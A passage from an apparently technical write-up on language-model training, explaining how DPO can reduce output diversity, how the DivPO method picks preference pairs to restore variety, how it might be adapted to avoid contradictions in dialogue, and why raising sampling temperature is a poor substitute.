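Real training departs from this ideal in at least two ways. People and reward models rarely rate all consistent replies equally, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies one reply's likelihood relative to another by 2.7. DPO also learns from a limited set of pairs, so the squeezing effect can still occur. Lanchantin and colleagues found that ordinary DPO reduced diversity, and reduced it more when the model kept generating its own training replies, because each loss of variety carried over into the next round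 of data.

Their remedy, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of replies and a reward model scores them. The preferred reply is the most unusual of those with high scores, and the rejected reply is the most typical of those with low scores. "Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, or containing words that few other replies in the pool contain.

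They tested DivPO by asking Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Over 10,000 answers to the same prompt, DivPO produced up to 45.6% more variety in these attributes than DPO trained in the same way, and up to 30% more than the original model, without a loss of quality. This test measures variety among acceptable answers to a single prompt, which the experiments on contradictions do not measure, but it involves no conversation and gives the model nothing to contradict.

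Adapting the method to contradictions looks straightforward. A detector would sort each pool of replies into consistent and contradictory, and the model would learn to prefer the rarest consistent reply to the most common contradictory one. Rejecting common contradictions should also limit squeezing, since the effect is strongest when training pushes down improbable replies. The main danger is that the rarest reply the detector accepts may be nonsense. *DIVE* (2025), a study of models that train on their own answers, found that selecting for diversity alone could reduce accuracy, and therefore removed poor answers first. A dialogue version would need to check replies for fluency as well as contradiction.

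Training as usual and then raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities before sampling, works badly as a simpler way to restore variety because it also makes the unwanted words more likely. After many unlikelihood steps in the four-word example, the contradictory word had a probability of 1%, and the alternatives' shares of the rest were 74%, 20% and 6%. A temperature of 2 returns those shares to about 55%, 29% and 16%, close to the original 50%, 33% and 17%, but raises the contradictory word to 6%. Verine and colleagues show more generally that beyond some point a higher temperature reduces recall, because too much probability goes to unacceptable words. They recommend training for wide coverage and lowering the temperature later if the output needs to be more precise.
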